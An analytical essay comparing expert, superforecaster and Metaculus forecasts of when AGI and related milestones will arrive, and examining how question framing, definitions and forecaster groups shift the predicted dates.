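Forecasts for a single milestone also depend on how the question is asked. People who named years put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away, while people who gave probabilities thought it only 10% likely within 50 years. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away when they asked one way and 34 when they asked the other. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects of this kind at 10 to 15 years, which is slightly low for this example. These effects are large, but much smaller than the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

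Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the rest, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. One is that respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when answering about HLMI but not about FAOL, so someone who expects a war or a collapse to halt research could give a later date for FAOL. This difference can't explain much. By Adamczewski's calculation, the average curve puts the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2047 and the chance of FAOL at 20% by 2051. If FAOL arrives whenever HLMI does, the chance of FAOL is at least the chance of HLMI multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs. For disruption to account for the drop from 50% to 20%, respondents would have to expect at least a 60% chance of one that derails AI research by about 2050.

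The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone asked about "every task" without any examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, so some of these answers may already look wrong.

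The earlier version also suggests that respondents may have pictured different things. They could have thought of "tasks" as work on a computer and "occupations" as including physical work, although neither definition makes that distinction. If so, part of the gap reflects a real difference in difficulty between the milestones respondents imagined, rather than the ones they read about. The 2047 date may then be a forecast for something easier than machines doing literally everything.

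Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in them, and projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the direct answer for HLMI (24 years) than to the one for FAOL (93 years). This slightly favors the earlier date, but each projection covers a single area of AI, and reaching human level in every area would take longer than in the typical one.

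### Whether full automation means deployment

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap differently, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which would make it a forecast of a later stage. The questionnaire contradicts this. Its definitions of FAOL and HLMI both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and FAOL counts an occupation when machines *could* be built to do it, even if employers haven't replaced anyone.

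The mistake is easy to make because AI Impacts' summary page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), quotes only the last part of the FAOL definition and omits the instruction about feasibility. Grace, Stewart and colleagues think some respondents may also have taken FAOL to require adoption, "contrary to the question wording". If many did, Sarma and colleagues describe what those respondents had in mind, but not what AI Impacts asked.

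Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as a sign that dates "differ enormously by definition". The survey is weak evidence for that, because the two written definitions are nearly the same and the stricter one has the earlier date. It is much better evidence that researchers don't have stable views about when AI will match people at everything.

### Which date people quote

Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 version of the paper. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

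This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the critics' charge, though the people choosing the milestone were authors citing a survey, not forecasters. Six of the seven articles quoted the milestone with the earlier date and left out a nearly identical one dated 69 years later, in the next century. There are innocent reasons for this. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, the paper presents it first, and its definition sounds more like what people mean by AGI. Seven articles is also a very small sample.

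Adamczewski recommends treating the two questions as versions of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. With that change and a different way of averaging, full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The effect on near-term forecasts is large, since the HLMI answers alone reach 20% by 2031. Having a single forecast makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But pooling is right only if the two wordings err by similar amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and would rather people quoted a range than a median date.

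### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus's two questions about AGI have written criteria that differ in difficulty. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the harder one asks the same about the first "general" system. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria, all of which a single system has to meet.

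| Ability | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used in a chatbot contest, the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the exam | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test and 90% on average |
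| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems with the first answer |
| Learning a game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median date in late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

The harder question adds a tougher conversation test and tests of expert knowledge, programming and robotics. It drops the video game, so a system could in principle meet the harder milestone first, though forecasters don't expect that. About 1,800 forecasters had answered the harder question, and the range shown beside their median ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

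Both questions set a lower bar than many uses of "AGI" imply. Neither requires a system to hold down a job, remember what it learned last month or make a discovery. The easier question's text describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder question requires more than most people can do, since few could average 90% across dozens of academic subjects, but a system could do that and still fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile professional. The harder question is stricter than the institute's definition on physical work, which that definition excludes.

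Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the next step up, and the median answer has been less than half the gap between the median dates for the two milestones. When the forum post appeared, the dates were 57 months apart, but the median answer to the gap question was about 26 months. In October 2025, the figures were about 68 and 32.8 months. The title of the gap question also refers to the first *superintelligent* AI, which sounds harder than the "general" system and should make the answer longer, though the post's author found that the question used the same definition.

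Part of the answer is that medians don't subtract. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI arrives after | Lag | General AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years |

The forecaster's median date is 2 years away for weak AGI and 7 years away for general AI, a difference of 5 years, but the median lag between them is only 2 years. These forecasts are consistent, since the difference between the median dates is likely to exceed the median lag when a few futures have very long lags. The answers on Metaculus have that shape, with a median lag of 33 months and a range from 9 to 135 months.

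The answers also differ partly because different groups of people answered the questions. Only 332 people had answered the gap question, compared with 1,700 or more for each of the others, and commenters on the post add that people forget to update old forecasts. So the same website gives two estimates of how much time the harder bar adds, one under three years and one more than five.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

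In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, to forecast the arrival of AGI under its strict definition. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median superforecaster put the median date at 2047, and the median expert put it at 2050.

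The question was whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so if panelists are slow to recognize it, the forecast date will be later than its actual arrival. Questions of this type have already caused confusion. Comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, describe an error in how the institute had presented forecasts of what panelists would conclude, and thank it for revising the report.

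The panel also forecast the effects of AI by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium" and an 11% chance that it would rank higher. Together, that is a 35% chance of a change roughly as large as Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires. The same panel's median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of an 80% chance). The comparison is rough because it mixes averages and medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

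The panel may have underestimated near-term progress. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The institute's first large exercise on these questions was a tournament in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar reports the results on AI in a post written with the institute. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, which leaves the definition to his judgment at the time. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, while the experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Only 12 to 15 experts answered.

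A second question from the tournament used nearly the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists these milestones and a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Samotsvety's milestone was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% of ability who had access to experts.

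| Milestone | Group | Asked | Median date | Probability by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | 20% by 2031 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply (FAOL) | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 | Under 10% |
| Metaculus "weakly general" AI | Metaculus users | October 2025 | October 2027 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus "general" AI | Metaculus users | October 2025 | June 2033 | Over 25% |
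| 90th-percentile professional in all non-physical jobs | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Under 20% |
| Same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Not published |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 2022 | Between 2050 and 2100 | 1% |
| Same | Experts | 2022 | Soon after 2050 | 3% |
| Written tests without robotics | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 | Under 5% |
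| Same | Experts | 2022 | 2046 | About 5% |
| Hostile Turing test against a top-5% person | Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2043 | 31% |

The figure for "general" AI is based on the assumption that the range Metaculus displayed covers the middle half of the distribution. Adamczewski calculated the 20% for HLMI from the average curve.

Comparing rows of the table doesn't show how much a stricter milestone delays a date, because the group, the year and the wording also change from row to row. HLMI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI in almost every respect. It covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the institute allows them to cost five times as much. By the nesting rule, one person's date for HLMI should be no earlier than their date for the institute's AGI, unless they expect the panel to be very slow to recognize AGI. Yet the researchers of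 2023 put HLMI at 2047, three years before the experts' date for the easier milestone, even though they made their forecast two and a half years before the experts did, when AI was much weaker.

### Harder milestones for the same forecasters

Hadshar's post has the clearest evidence on how stricter definitions affect forecasts, because many of the same people answered several questions. After the 2022 tournament, the institute sent participants a survey on two further milestones. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that causes a comparably profound transformation. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak.

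| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070, as a substitute for human labor | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, as growth above 15% | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 86% | 87% |
| Growth above 15% in any year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Probabilities fall sharply as the milestone gets harder, even when forecasters have more time. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm this century that AGI exists, but thought economic growth above 15% would almost certainly not happen. Treating the 75% as the chance of an economic explosion would overstate their forecast by a factor of 25. The first and fourth rows come from the tournament and rest on at most 31 superforecasters and 14 experts. The other rows come from the follow-up survey, which offered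 no reward for accuracy.

Part of this drop again comes from framing. The last two milestones defined by growth use the same condition, so the one with the later deadline should have the higher probability, but all three groups gave it a lower one. Experts on AI, for example, gave 15% to "transformative AI" by 2070 but 5% to the same growth rate at any time before 2100. The name "transformative AI" seems to have raised their answers even though they had the definition in front of them, which supports the suspicion that some forecasters respond to the label rather than the criteria.

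On October 31, 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for "weakly general" AI and 2040 for "general" AI, the harder milestone. Three years later, the gap had shrunk from 12 years to less than six, because the date for the harder milestone had moved seven years earlier while the other had hardly changed. The criteria stayed the same, so Metaculus users apparently came to see the two milestones as closer together.

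### Similar milestones for different forecasters

The choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of milestone. In October 2022, superforecasters in the tournament put their set of written tests at 2060, while Metaculus users put a very similar set at 2040. The Metaculus version also required robotics, which most people would consider harder than a video game, so the difference in definitions can't explain why its date was 20 years earlier.

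Samotsvety's members were also skilled forecasters, and their milestone was similar, a hard Turing test. They gave it a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave their tests a 5% chance by 2035. ChatGPT came out in the three months between the two forecasts, which must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The groups differ partly because people choose to join them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who entered a forecasting survey, having found it mainly on X or in a newsletter about AI. They were mostly junior, and tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts avoids much of this self-selection by writing to every author it can find, but those of its respondents who took their first degree in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

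The 2026 panel is the exception, because its experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same date. The earlier disagreement between such groups may have shrunk, but it is hard to be sure because the institute asked about a different milestone. Superforecasters' chance of AGI by about 2050 roughly doubled, from 21% in 2022 to about 40% in 2026. The experts' chance fell slightly over the same period, from 45.5% to about 40%, although AI had improved enormously. The experts faced a stricter definition in 2026, and the 2022 figure came from a handful of people, so the drop can't mean that experts thought progress had gone backward.

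In the 2023 debate about remote jobs, three people answered the same question, and their medians ranged from 4 to 40 years. This 36-year spread is larger than most of the differences between milestones in the table, though not the doubtful 69-year one.

### When a stricter milestone hardly changes the date

How far a date moves when the bar is raised depends mainly on the lag the forecaster expects between the easier milestone and the harder one. If the easier milestone has a 22% chance of arriving within ten years, the harder one has a 20% chance with a mean lag of one year and an 8% chance with a mean lag of ten years.

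AI Impacts measured one lag almost directly. It asked researchers to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. If the probability rises steadily in between, it passes 50% after about 24 years. For a typical AI researcher in 2023, then, raising the bar from "better than people at everything" to "vastly better" added more than two decades to the date, so the 2047 date for HLMI is too early to quote as the arrival of superintelligence.

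The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects a harder milestone to move the date by only months. Lifland and colleagues start from a narrow milestone, Automated Coder, which concerns only programming. The project's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, forecasts that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. For these forecasters, the definition matters less than whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement enough to keep these dates so close together.

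AI researchers disagree about how much automating research would speed up progress. AI Impacts asked them whether it is broadly correct that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought this likely or quite likely, 24% thought the chances about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The forecasters with the earliest dates mostly agree with the 29%. In the view of the 47%, AI that can do AI research and AI that can do everything are probably years or decades apart, so it matters a great deal which one a headline refers to.
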